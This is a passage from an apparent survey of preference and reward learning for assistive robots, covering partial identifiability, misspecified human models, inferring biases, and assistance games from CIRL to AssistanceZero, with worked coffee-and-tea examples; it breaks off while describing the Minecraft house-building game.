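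Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, measure how much value a robot's choice could lose because of the remaining ambiguity. Suppose the robot learned in a kitchen with only a hand grinder, so it does not know whether the person minds noise. In a new kitchen, an electric grinder is worth 1 if they don't mind and −1 if they do, and a hand grinder is worth 0.8 either way. Compared with the better option, choosing the electric grinder could lose 1.8, and choosing the hand grinder could lose at most 0.2. Lazzati and Metelli recommend the choice with the smallest worst-case loss, here the hand grinder, and use the size of that loss to measure how uninformative the evidence is for choosing a grinder.

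Their method doesn't use a prior. A Bayesian robot that was 95% sure the person didn't mind noise would expect 0.9 from the electric grinder and choose it. That choice can be sensible, but the 95% comes entirely from the robot's prior, and nothing the person did in the old kitchen could have changed it.

### Watching the person in other environments

Watching someone in a second environment might reveal preferences that their behaviour in the first did not. Amin and Singh give the example of someone who always takes the shortest route through a maze to square x. This person may value only x, or they may also like square y, which lies on the way. A maze where the routes to x and y separate can reveal whether they like y. If they then go to y when it is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11 steps away, the robot also learns something about how much they value y relative to x.

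Amin and Singh prove that a robot free to design any environment can learn how much a person values each state, except for the zero point and unit of the scale, as long as the person prefers some states to others. The robot first pairs up the states and lets the person stay in one or move to the other, which halves the number of candidates for the best state each time. It finds the worst state in the same way. For each remaining state, it then lets the person stay there or move on to a gamble between the best and worst states, as in the standard gamble of decision analysis. The number of environments needed grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the error the robot will accept.

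Usually the robot can choose only from a limited list of environments. Amin and Singh suggest that it always pick the one guaranteed to eliminate the most reward functions. If the best possible plan uses n environments, this rule needs n times a logarithmic factor to do almost as well. They ran simulations on 10-by-10 grids in which one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. Even the best method that used a single environment misjudged the value of some square by more than 5.

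*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) adds a known goal to each task. A self-driving car might get a known reward for parking, while the passenger also has unstated preferences, such as not boxing in the neighbours. The known reward fixes the scale of the unknown rewards, so only an additive constant remains undetermined. If the robot can choose the tasks, the number of demonstrations it needs to estimate the unknown rewards to within ε grows with log(1/ε), regardless of the number of states. When those rewards lie between −1 and 1 and ε is 0.1, four demonstrations are enough, because each one halves the range of possible rewards for every state at once.

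Learning preferences is much harder if someone other than the robot sets the tasks. The robot proposes a plan for each task, and the person demonstrates a better one only if the plan falls short by more than ε. The robot keeps an ellipsoid of possible preferences and plans using the point at its centre. Each correction cuts the ellipsoid through the centre, and the robot fits a smaller ellipsoid around what is left. Amin and colleagues prove that the number of mistakes grows no faster than d² log(d/ε), where d is now the number of unknown preference weights. With ten weights and a tolerance of 0.1, their formula allows up to about 1,065 mistakes. They also prove that, in the worst case, the number of mistakes grows at least as fast as d log(1/ε) for any method. The robot may never identify the preferences, for instance if it keeps getting the same task, but in that case it can already choose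 an acceptable plan.

### When the person's rationality is also unknown

Both papers assume that the person acts optimally. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens when the robot must also learn how rational the person is. They describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's skill and biases. The robot sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R). Suppose the person always makes coffee.

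| Planner | Reward for coffee | Reward for tea | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the best option | 1 | 0 | Makes coffee |
| Always picks the worst option | −1 | 0 | Makes coffee |
| Makes coffee regardless | 0 | 0 | Makes coffee |

Any reward function fits any behaviour, because for every reward, some planner produces that behaviour. In the noisy-choice formula for a single choice, changing the sign of both β and the reward leaves their product, and so the predicted behaviour, the same. Observing the person in more environments doesn't help, because someone who pursues R and someone who perfectly thwarts −R act alike in all of them. This ambiguity matters because the robot's best action under R can be its worst under −R. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the robot does, its loss would be at least half the largest possible under some reward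 function that fits the behaviour.

The natural remedy is to prefer simple explanations, as scientists do. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Their argument goes as follows:

1. Running a planner on its reward function produces the behaviour, and the instruction to do so is short. No pair that fits can therefore be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
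2. A few extra symbols turn the behaviour into an absurd pair, such as a planner that ignores rewards together with a reward of zero. Another absurd pair combines a planner that grabs the largest immediate reward with a reward function that pays 1 for whatever the person in fact does. These pairs are therefore close to the simplest possible.
3. Two minus signs turn any pair (p, R) into (−p, −R), so a sensible account of the person is about as simple as its exact opposite.
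4. A sensible account is probably more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation.

The first three steps are proved for any programming language in which the basic operations are short. The fourth step, the weakest part of the argument, is a conjecture supported by the variety of human judgements about what is rational and the long failure to find a simple theory. If the behaviour really does come from wants and a flawed way of pursuing them, a sensible account could be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour. Even then, the reversed account would be only a few symbols longer, and the size of that gap depends on the programming language.

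Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the robot needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about what people value or what counts as rational that the robot cannot learn from observation alone. They think people share many of these assumptions, since people often agree about when someone else is being irrational.

Evidence about how a person thinks could also help. In one example, Alice has a strong poker hand, but her opponent Bob is playing as if his is stronger. She stays in. She may want the money and expect to win because of the odds of the cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and expect to lose because of how he is playing. Her move fits both explanations, but the steps of her reasoning would differ. To use those steps as evidence, the robot would have to know what the parts of her reasoning refer to, which requires further assumptions.

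### Why the update rule matters more than the prior

Suppose the robot thinks there is a 90% chance that the person always picks the drink they want and a 10% chance that they always pick the other one. It starts with a 50% belief that they want coffee rather than tea. When they make coffee, its belief rises to 90% and stays there, however many more mornings they do the same. If the robot had instead thought there was a 90% chance that the person always picks the drink they don't want, the same mornings would have left it 90% sure that they want tea.

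In *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?*, Armstrong discusses the common proposal to give an AI a prior over preferences and let it update. He argues that nearly all of the problem lies in the update, which needs a "bridging law" to connect what people do with what they want. One such law is that the person knows their own reward function and is noisily rational. Under that law, if a robot gives someone heroin and they ask for more, the request is evidence that they wanted heroin all along.

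A commenter replied that a robot reasoning as a single Bayesian learner would not give someone heroin to make them easier to please, because it cannot expect to push its own belief in a chosen direction. The commenter accepted that such a robot could still try the drug on someone, misread the result and keep giving it. Armstrong's candidate for a true law is that people have an imperfect impression of their reward function and are biased. The robot can't update on that until someone specifies how the impression is imperfect, what the biases are, and when a person the robot has altered still counts as the same person.

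## What happens when the robot's model of the person is wrong?

A robot interprets everything a person does through its observation model, so an error there affects everything it learns. A model is *misspecified* when the truth lies outside the possibilities it allows. The person may care about something that no candidate θ includes, or may choose in a way the observation model does not describe. More data bring a robot with a correct model closer to the truth, apart from the ambiguities that no amount of watching can remove, but they can make a robot with a misspecified model increasingly sure of something false.

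### Confidence in the closest hypothesis

Suppose a person has no preference between coffee and tea. Both drinks are on the table each morning, and the person takes the nearer cup out of habit. Over ten mornings, the coffee is nearer eight times. The robot ignores where the cups stand, starts with even odds that the person prefers coffee or tea, and assumes that each choice matches the person's preference 80% of the time. Each coffee multiplies the odds of a coffee preference by four and each tea divides them by four, so after ten mornings the odds are 4⁶, or 4,096 to 1. After a hundred mornings in the same proportion, the robot has become even more certain of a preference the person doesn't have, with odds of 4⁶⁰ (about 10³⁶) to 1.

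The robot can't detect its mistake from how often the person takes coffee, because under its model someone who really prefers coffee would also take it eight times in ten. It could detect the mistake from the cups' positions, which it ignored. The hypothesis that the person always takes the nearer cup predicts all ten choices with certainty, while the coffee hypothesis gives them a probability of 0.8⁸ × 0.2², about 0.0067. A robot that considered both hypotheses, starting at even odds, would favour the nearer-cup hypothesis by 149 to 1.

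Often none of the robot's hypotheses predicts the behaviour well. The belief then gathers around whichever one predicts it least badly, as measured by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*:

D = Σ_a p(a) ln [p(a) / q(a)].

Here p(a) is how often the person takes action a, and q(a) is how often they would take it according to the hypothesis. D is zero if the two always agree. If the person takes coffee 60% of the time, D is 0.105 for the hypothesis that they want coffee and 0.382 for the hypothesis that they want tea. On average, each morning multiplies the odds for coffee by e raised to the difference between these two values, about 1.32. After a hundred mornings with 60 coffees, the odds are about a trillion to one. Both hypotheses are wrong about this person, since they predict an 80–20 split, but Bayes' rule only compares them with each other.

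Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions the posterior becomes confined to a particular set of parameter values even though the model is wrong. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the theory to very flexible models. They showed that the posterior concentrates near the point of smallest divergence from the true distribution, and how fast it does so.

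Berk's set can contain more than one value, and he gave an example in which the belief never settles among them. The same can happen in the kitchen if the person picks at random. The two hypotheses are then equally bad, and the odds depend only on which drink is ahead and by how much. After a hundred mornings, chance will put one drink ahead by ten or more over a third of the time, which gives odds of at least a million to one. If the robot watches for long enough, the other drink will take the lead and the robot will become just as sure of the opposite.

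A wrong model can still lead to the right conclusion. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that someone who fits a curve to noisy data and wrongly assumes normally distributed errors can find the right curve. But a wrong model can also make the robot too confident or not confident enough. If θ is a continuous quantity, such as how strongly a person likes coffee, the robot can give a range that it believes contains the value with 95% probability. *Variational bagging* (2025) notes that when the model is wrong, such a range generally can't be expected to contain even the best-fitting value 95% of the time. According to *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023), the range can be too narrow or too wide, depending on how the data really arise.

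### Where the errors come from

People have systematic biases, and modelling these as random noise works poorly. In a 2017 essay, Steinhardt and Evans describe Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and puts it off until the last day. Their first model assumes that she acts optimally apart from random noise. An optimal person would do the task on the first day or never, so after six days of waiting the model assigns a very high probability to Alice not caring about the task. When she finally does it, the estimate of how much she cares returns roughly to where it began, because under this model only a high level of noise can explain her behaviour. Their second model allows for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give immediate costs and rewards disproportionate weight, and it never assigns a high probability to her not caring.

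A robot can also make mistakes when a person has a preference it cannot represent. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a person who pushes a robot arm because they want it to stay further from their body. The robot considers distance from the table but not distance from people. Because the push also happened to move the arm closer to the table, the robot infers that the person wants it to work closer to the table.

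The robot can also be wrong about which options the person had. Suppose someone who prefers tea finds the box empty and makes coffee, while the robot believes there was tea. The robot updates towards believing that the person prefers coffee, and repeats this mistake every morning while the box remains empty. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) identifies this as the most extreme case. It also finds that some mistakes about the options do much less harm than others, so a designer who is unsure could deliberately err in the safer direction.

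A robot can make similar mistakes when it misjudges a person's skill or knowledge. Steinhardt and Evans point out that a robot that overestimates what someone can do may conclude that they strongly prefer not to do it. If a person never makes espresso because they can't work the machine, a robot that thinks they can will see no reason to explain how it works. Steinhardt and Evans also describe someone who walks to a café that has already closed. A robot that assumes the person knew this would infer that they wanted a walk.

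A robot can easily miss a person's long-term plans because getting them wrong barely reduces its predictive accuracy. If someone does boring work for 99 days to achieve something on day 100, the theory that they enjoy boring work predicts 99% of their actions. A theory that includes the goal could predict all of them, but a small error in the plan it infers would bring it below 99%. People who work towards a goal may also work differently, in ways that a good model would pick up. Steinhardt and Evans consider this objection reasonable but not reassuring, because for years language models that predicted each word from the previous few did better than models built on grammar, although linguists had good reasons to think grammar was the underlying mechanism.

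Some patterns of choice don't fit any reward function. Suppose a person picks coffee over tea, tea over juice, and juice over coffee. A reward function gives each drink a number, and no three numbers can be in that order. If the robot offers each pair equally often and uses the noisy-choice model, the best-fitting reward function gives all three drinks the same value. The robot then concludes that the person doesn't care which drink they get, even if they make the same choice from each pair every time.

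If the robot does not offer every pair, it may reach a different wrong answer. Suppose it is sure that the person likes juice least, but unsure whether they prefer coffee or tea. Putting out three cups is slightly more trouble than putting out two, so it offers only coffee and tea, sees the person take coffee, and concludes that coffee is their favorite. But the same person might take tea most often when all three drinks are offered.

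### How much a small error can matter

No model of human behaviour will be exactly right, so it matters whether a nearly right one is good enough. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) work out which errors each standard model tolerates if the robot has unlimited data. Their weaker criterion requires the learned reward function to lead to the same optimal behaviour as the true one, and their stronger criterion requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

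| Robot's assumption | Errors that leave optimal behaviour right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| The person always acts optimally | None | None |
| The person is noisily rational | Any, if the person takes the best actions most often and every action sometimes | Only a wrong β |

Suppose someone prefers coffee to tea and tea to juice, but chooses coffee 60% of the time, juice 30% and tea 10%. A robot with the noisy-choice model will correctly learn that coffee is best but will wrongly rank juice above tea. Alice's behavior is outside what the model can tolerate, because on most days her usual action is not her best one. The great harm found earlier from assuming too high a β came from drawing strong conclusions from a few choices. With unlimited data, a wrong β changes only the scale of the learned rewards, though that can still matter to a robot that averages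 over several reward functions.

None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong account of what actions lead to. If the robot is wrong about how likely an action's outcomes are, it can misjudge the value of each outcome, because it can learn at most the action's average value from behaviour. A wrong discount factor causes errors with the kind of reward function, described earlier, that gives reward in advance and takes it back later. Suppose someone receives 900 for boiling the kettle, then −999 for making coffee or −1,000 for making tea, and 0 for leaving at the start. With a discount factor of 0.9, boiling the kettle and making coffee is worth 900 − 0.9 × 999 = 0.9, so this person makes coffee. With a discount factor of 0.91, it is worth −9.09, so they leave. If the true factor is 0.91 but the robot assumes 0.9, it will see them leave and conclude that they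 don't want coffee enough to make it, even though someone with this reward function would make coffee if the robot's assumed discount factor were correct.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measured how far the inferred reward function can be from the true one. Their distance runs from 0, when the two functions rank all policies in the same order, to 1. No matter how small the error in the assumed discount factor, they could not guarantee a distance below 0.5, which they consider very large. Small errors about behaviour can be worse still. Suppose coffee is worth 0.001 more than tea to one person and 0.001 less to another. At β = 1, they choose coffee 50.025% and 49.975% of the time, so an error of 0.05 percentage points in the observed frequencies is enough to confuse two people with opposite preferences.

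Both examples are somewhat artificial. Few people have rewards of 900 and −999 that almost cancel, and a mistake about someone who barely cares which drink they get does little damage. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that ruling out some reward functions beforehand might avoid the worst results, as long as the true one isn't ruled out.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic, although they begin with a severe result of their own. In any task with continuous actions, a person's behaviour can be arbitrarily close to the robot's model and still lead the robot to a reward estimate whose squared error is more than half the largest possible. In their example, a person picks a point between 0 and 1, and the best point is the person's θ. The person behaves as the robot expects, except that if their θ is nearly zero,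 they are a billion times more likely than expected to pick from a tiny interval that happens to contain the one choice the robot has seen. If that choice was 0.9, the robot will infer a high θ when the true value is close to zero.

Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely, because someone would have to place the oddity exactly where the data fall. They therefore look for conditions that exclude it and prove that, on average over possible datasets,

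squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × D,

where D is now the average divergence between the person's true behaviour and the robot's model in the situations the person meets. If c is 1 and D is 0.01, the expected squared error is at most 0.02. The constant c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, it requires that raising the reward for chocolate never make someone who prefers chocolate switch to vanilla. The proof also assumes that only one reward function fits the data best.

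Hong and colleagues prove that when a person uses the wrong discount factor, D grows at most in proportion to the error. This seems to contradict Skalse and Abate, but Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward function, which excludes the family of shaped rewards behind Skalse and Abate's result. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption fails in most real cases and that nobody has shown when strong log-concavity should hold. They also consider squared error a poor measure, because two reward functions with small values can be close together but rank everything in opposite order. Hong and colleagues themselves describe a simple navigation task that violates the log-concavity condition.

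Hong and colleagues also tested the idea with data from ten people who played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players' combined behaviour, then had a robot infer where the pad was. The robot's model of the player at first assumed nearly perfect piloting. As the researchers made this model more like the imitation, the robot's estimate improved, and there was no sign that a small error in the model caused a disastrous error in the estimate. This is encouraging evidence that better models of people help, but the robot had to learn only one number, and a household's preferences involve many more.

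### Noticing that no hypothesis fits

Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses on the robot's list, so the robot needs another way to notice that all of them are bad. One option is to treat β as unknown and infer it together with θ. If the person's behaviour looks far from optimal under every θ, the estimate of β falls, and with a low β the robot learns little from what the person does.

Over ten mornings, the person who chooses coffee 60% of the time picks six coffees and four teas. A robot that fixes β so that choices are 80% reliable then assigns a probability of 0.94 to the person wanting coffee. A second robot starts out thinking it equally likely that the choices are 80% reliable and that they are random. After the same ten mornings, it assigns a probability of 0.81 to the choices being random and only 0.58 to the person wanting coffee. After a hundred mornings in the same proportion,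 the second robot's probability for coffee is almost exactly 0.5, while the first robot's odds in favor of coffee are a trillion to one.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues applied this idea to pushes on a robot arm. Inferring β and θ together was too slow to do while the arm was moving, so their 2018 method estimates β first. It looks at how a push changed the features the robot knows about and calculates the gentlest push that would have had the same effect. The estimate is

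β = k / (2 × (effort of the actual push − effort of the gentlest push)),

where k is the number of dimensions in which the person can push and effort is the squared size of the push. With k = 7, an excess effort of 0.5 gives a β of 7, and an excess of 9 gives about 0.4. A person who wants the arm nearer the table will push it down, whereas a mostly sideways push is an inefficient way to achieve that and probably had some other purpose. The robot then scales its update by the probability that the push concerned something it knows about, and if that probability is zero it doesn't update at all.

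Bobu and colleagues had twelve people correct a robot arm carrying a cup. The participants adjusted the arm's distance from the table, its distance from themselves, or the angle of the cup, and the study varied which of these features the robot knew about. The estimates of β were significantly higher when the robot knew about the feature the person meant to correct. When it didn't, the push still changed the other features noticeably, so a robot that learned from every push would have learned things nobody intended. In a further study with people and a learning robot, the method reduced this unintended learning.

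In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) extended the approach to demonstrations, with a joint belief over θ and β. They point out that a robot may be able to explain a person's actions fairly well with the features it has, and mistake the rest for noise. For example, "prefers coffee, 80% reliable" perfectly fits the choices of the person who takes the nearer cup, and β stays high. A longer list of hypotheses makes this mistake more likely, because one of them will usually fit any single action. The robot then needs many varied observations to find that no hypothesis fits them all. Even when the method detects that something is missing, it doesn't identify what, so the arm still ignores its distance from the person who wanted it further away.

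### Learning the biases as well

A robot that knows which biases people tend to have can infer a person's biases together with their preferences, as the second model of Alice did. De Peuter and Kaski (2023) do this in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* for an assistant that gives advice while the person makes the decisions. In their model, the person first makes a noisy choice of the best action they can think of, then makes a noisy choice between that action and the assistant's suggestion. The second choice has its own β because comparing two options is easier.

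People judge a suggestion by their own understanding of the problem, so someone who misunderstands it may reject good advice. An assistant that did not allow for this would conclude that they dislike the result. De Peuter and Kaski's assistant jointly infers the person's biases and reward function, and considers that some suggestions will reveal more about them than others. In simulations of planning a day trip and managing a shop's stock, it did better than an assistant that ignored biases, and better than systems that first learned the reward function and then took over the decisions.

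The simulated people had biases that the assistant's model could represent. Real people may have others. Armstrong and Mindermann's result means that the assistant could not learn an unrestricted set of biases from behaviour alone, so somebody has to supply a list of plausible ones.

If the robot models a person's biases correctly, they can even help it learn the person's preferences. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated a robot inferring how much a driver cared about speed from how they merged into traffic. A driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same whatever their preference, so watching them reduced the robot's uncertainty by only 0.004 from an initial 1.39 or so. A driver who planned only three steps ahead would swerve off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and otherwise merged normally. Because the robot knew how short-sighted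 this driver was, watching them reduced its uncertainty by 0.696, about half the total. In small random environments, seven of the eight kinds of irrationality tested made behaviour more informative than perfect rationality at some strength, the exception being a distorted perception of gains and losses.

The same irrationality did a lot of harm when the robot mistook it for noise. In some cases, a robot that assumed noisy rationality ended up giving the true reward function a lower probability than it started with, so it would have done better not to learn at all. However, the model did not have to be exact. A robot that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength often did much better than one that assumed noise, and so did a robot that confused two forms of short-sightedness.

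Chan and colleagues used simulations partly because nobody has an independent record of a real person's true reward function to compare with the robot's estimate. Asking people what they want doesn't solve this, since their biases may affect what they report. Chan and colleagues also suggest that people could learn to act short-sightedly on purpose when demonstrating a task, so that robots learn more from them.

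## How do assistance games combine learning with acting?

In inverse reinforcement learning, the robot learns by watching a person. But a household robot can't spend its first month only watching, and what it does in that month affects what it observes. An assistance game treats learning and helping as one problem, so a single calculation covers when to act, when to wait and how to interpret the person's actions. Hadfield-Menell explained the motive in a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast about AI risk research. He said that researchers can adjust a robot in the laboratory until it does what they intended, but in the real world it often has to get the details right at the first attempt.

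### The rules of the game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the game by the following parts.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| S | States of the world, which both players can see | Kettle cold or hot, cup empty or full |
| A_H | The person's actions | Take out the coffee jar, take out the tea box, do nothing |
| A_R | The robot's actions | Boil the kettle, make coffee, make tea, wait |
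| T | Probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions | A kettle that is switched on gets hot |
| Θ | The possible values of θ | Coffee, tea |
| R | The shared reward, which depends on the state, both actions and θ | 1 for the right drink, 0 otherwise |
| P₀ | The prior over the first state and θ | Kettle cold, 70% coffee |
| γ | The discount factor | 0.9 |

The game starts by drawing the first state and θ at random from P₀. The person sees both, while the robot sees only the state but knows the prior. In each round, both players look at the state and choose actions at the same time. Suppose the person takes out the tea box while the robot boils the kettle. Both receive the reward for that round, which is 0 because nobody has a drink yet, and each sees what the other did. The kettle is now hot and the robot's belief has moved towards tea. In the next round it can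 make tea or wait for more evidence, but each round of delay multiplies the value of the drink by 0.9.

The robot tries to maximize a reward it cannot observe, so its policy can depend only on past states and actions. If it could observe the reward, it could learn the human's preferences, θ, by pouring a cup of coffee and checking the reward it received.

A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that together earn the highest expected reward. The reward function doesn't directly reward teaching or learning, so the person has a reason to be informative, and the robot to pay attention, only because a better-informed robot earns more for both of them.

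### When the person is part of the environment

An older model is nearly the same game, except that only the assistant chooses a policy. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, describe an assistant that helps someone with a hidden goal, such as a dish to cook or a folder to find. The person picks the goal from a known list, and the two then take turns, with the assistant free to pass. The assistant sees every action but not the goal, and all rewards are the person's. The person's policy is fixed and gives the probability of each of their actions for every state and goal. It need not be a good policy, but it cannot respond to how much the assistant has understood.

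This makes the assistant's problem a POMDP in which only the goal is hidden. Fern and colleagues prove that even this problem is PSPACE-complete, so it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and nobody knows a fast method for any of those. Their proof relies on a case in which the person's actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until it is too late to help, which they consider atypical of real assistance.

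They therefore also study an easier version. Just before each of the person's actions, the assistant offers help with one action. The person accepts if the help suits their goal, which earns a bonus of 1, and otherwise carries on without penalty. In this version, a short-sighted rule has an expected loss, compared with an assistant that knew the goal, of at most the entropy of the distribution over goals. This is easiest to see when each goal dictates a single next step. If the assistant offers help with the most probable step and is wrong, the step the person did take had a probability of at most one half, so each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining probability. With eight equally likely dishes, the assistant can be wrong at most three times.

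Fern and colleagues had people use assistants based on the general model in two game-like environments and in a program that offers shortcuts to the folder a user is looking for. The assistants substantially reduced the user's work in all three.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modeled the person as a second player because a fixed policy can't represent a person's reason to teach the robot. In the hidden-goal model, someone who wants tea is equally likely to reach for the tea box whether the robot is confused or certain, but in an assistance game, they might reach for it because the robot is confused.

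### Two players, one planner

Planning for two players is hard when each has seen events that the other hasn't, because each must allow for everything the other might have seen. General algorithms for this problem take doubly exponential time. In an assistance game, however, the person's only private information is θ, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to turn the game into a problem for a single decision-maker.

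A hypothetical coordinator sees everything both players see, but doesn't know θ. Each round, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the person a rule, such as "take out the jar if you want coffee and the box if you want tea". The person applies the rule to their θ. The coordinator sees which action results, updates its belief about θ by Bayes' rule, and issues the next instructions. Every pair of policies in the original game corresponds to a coordinator policy that earns the same reward, so the coordinator's best policy also gives the best pair.

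The coordinator's POMDP has |S| × |Θ| hidden states, one for each combination of a world state and a value of θ. For example, a kitchen with 12 states and two possible preferences gives 24 hidden states. If the person also received a private signal with four possible values in every round, the hidden state would have to include the whole series of signals, and there would be over a million possible series after ten rounds.

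The robot therefore needs to remember only its belief about θ. In any POMDP, the current belief contains everything from the past that is relevant to the future, and here the robot can see the state of the kitchen. If the robot has heard "coffee" once and "tea" once and its belief is back at 0.7, it can forget both answers and act as it would have at 0.7 without hearing them.

The optimal pair is the best the person and the robot could do if they had agreed on everything before the person learned θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program a person to follow such an agreement. There may also be several equally good pairs, and if the person follows one while the robot follows another, the robot could interpret the person taking out the tea box as a sign that they want coffee.

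### Acting when no more evidence will come

At some point the evidence may stop. The person goes into a long meeting, say, and wants a drink on the table when it ends. A robot in this position can average its reward functions into one, as described earlier, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this is optimal. If the robot has belief b over θ and follows some policy, its expected reward is

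Σ_θ b(θ) × E[ Σ_t γ^t R(s_t, a_t; θ) ].

Because the robot will see no more evidence, its actions can't depend on θ. The way the kitchen works doesn't depend on θ either, so any given course of events is equally likely whatever the person prefers. The two averages can therefore change places, which gives

E[ Σ_t γ^t R̄(s_t, a_t) ], where R̄(s, a) = Σ_θ b(θ) R(s, a; θ).

The result can be a compromise that is nobody's first choice. Suppose a coffee drinker values coffee at 1 and tea at 0, a tea drinker has the opposite values, and both value cocoa at 0.6. At a belief of 0.5, coffee and tea each have an average reward of 0.5, so the robot should make cocoa. But if the person will come out in the next round and say what they want, waiting is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so the robot should wait.

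Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state the theorem in terms of the mean of θ. Using the mean is equivalent to averaging the rewards if the reward is linear in θ, as in their example of a robot that makes paperclips and staples. Otherwise the robot has to average the rewards, not the parameters. If θ is someone's preferred tea temperature, and they are equally likely to want iced tea at 5 degrees or hot tea at 85, the mean of θ is 45 degrees, which is wrong in both cases.

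### Making the games small enough to solve

The coordinator has few hidden states but many actions, because a rule for the person must specify an action for every possible θ. There are |A_H|^|Θ| such rules, and each can be combined with any of the robot's actions. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a way to avoid searching through these rules.

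Their planner works backwards from the end of the game, as POMDP planners often do. A plan σ for the robot consists of an action to take now, a_R, and a follow-up plan v(a_H) for each action that the person might take. By the time the planner considers σ, it has already calculated what every follow-up plan is worth under every θ. The person knows both θ and the state, so the planner can simply look up which action would be best for them:

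α_σ(s, θ) = R(s, θ) + γ max_{a_H} Σ_{s′} T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R) × α_{v(a_H)}(s′, θ).

Here α_σ(s, θ) is the value of following σ from state s when the person's preference is θ. To choose among plans, the robot weights these values by its belief. The planner evaluates only the person's best response to σ, and Malik and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is still optimal.

They tested the method on a cooking game. At each step, the person and the robot each prepare one ingredient or none, and both score 1 if they complete the recipe the person has in mind. With two ingredients, each player has three actions.

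| Possible recipes | Actions to consider, standard planner | Actions to consider, new planner | Time, standard planner | Time, new planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 | 3 | 4.4 s | 0.07 s |
| 3 | 81 | 3 | 395 s | 0.11 s |
| 4 | 243 | 3 | Out of memory | 0.16 s |
| 6 | 2,187 | 3 | Out of memory | 0.31 s |

Malik and colleagues' new planner took five seconds to solve a game with three ingredients, while the standard planner had not finished after two hours. One of the games they solved had about 10 billion states.

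The same change lets the planner drop the assumption that the person always acts optimally. It replaces the maximum over a_H with an average weighted by how likely the person is to choose each action. Those probabilities only have to depend on the person's Q-values, as they do in the noisy-choice formula. The Q-values differ from those of someone acting alone because they account for how the robot will respond.

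### What a separate learning stage leaves out

In much work on reward learning, the robot first learns a reward function and then optimises it. In *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, Shah, Freire and colleagues (2020) show that this two-stage method amounts to an assistance game with extra restrictions. In the first stage, the robot may only ask questions and the person may only answer them. In the second, the robot acts and the person gives no more feedback, which is the situation the mean-reward theorem describes. Shah and colleagues take the person's way of responding as given, as Fern and colleagues did, so the robot again faces a POMDP. Lifting the restrictions makes three new kinds of behaviour possible, all of which the paper illustrates with a robot that has to bake a pie for someone who is at work and can't be reached.

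Every pie needs a crust, so the robot can make the crust now and ask about the filling later. Suppose the crust takes an hour, and the filling and baking take another. The person gets home at five, wants to eat at six, and is equally likely to want apple, blueberry or cherry. A two-stage robot that guesses the filling and starts at four will be right one time in three. A two-stage robot that finishes its questions before it starts cooking will serve the pie at seven. A robot that plans on later feedback starts the crust at four, asks about the filling at five and serves the right pie at six.

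Such a robot can also wait to ask a question until the answer matters. For example, it needs to know how the person likes to dispose of spoiled food only if some of the ingredients have gone bad. If a recipe has 20 such possible complications, each with a 5% chance, the robot will ask about one of them on average. A robot with a separate learning stage has to ask about all 20 beforehand or guess.

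If the person comes home early and helps make the pie, the robot can learn about their preference by watching which filling they pick up. It doesn't have to ask a question, and the person's help also gets the pie closer to done. Inverse reinforcement learning also uses ordinary actions, but in its two-stage form the robot finishes learning before it starts to help.

These advantages make planning harder, because the robot has to consider every way the conversation and the work might unfold together. A separate learning stage also lets engineers examine the finished reward function before any robot acts on it. Shah and colleagues demonstrated the three behaviours in very small simulated kitchens, which left open whether anyone could compute a good assistant for a task of realistic size.

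### A test with 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals

Earlier experiments with assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built a game with over 10⁴⁰⁰. A person and an assistant build a house together in a version of the block-building game Minecraft. The world has 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each holding one of ten types of block, including air. θ is the finished house, which comes from a collection that people built for an earlier project and which only the person can see. Both players gain a point for each block that either of them correctly places or removes, and lose one for each mistake. The assistant needs to know little about θ to help with some tasks, such as digging out a foundation that the person has outlined, but a lot to add the decorations.

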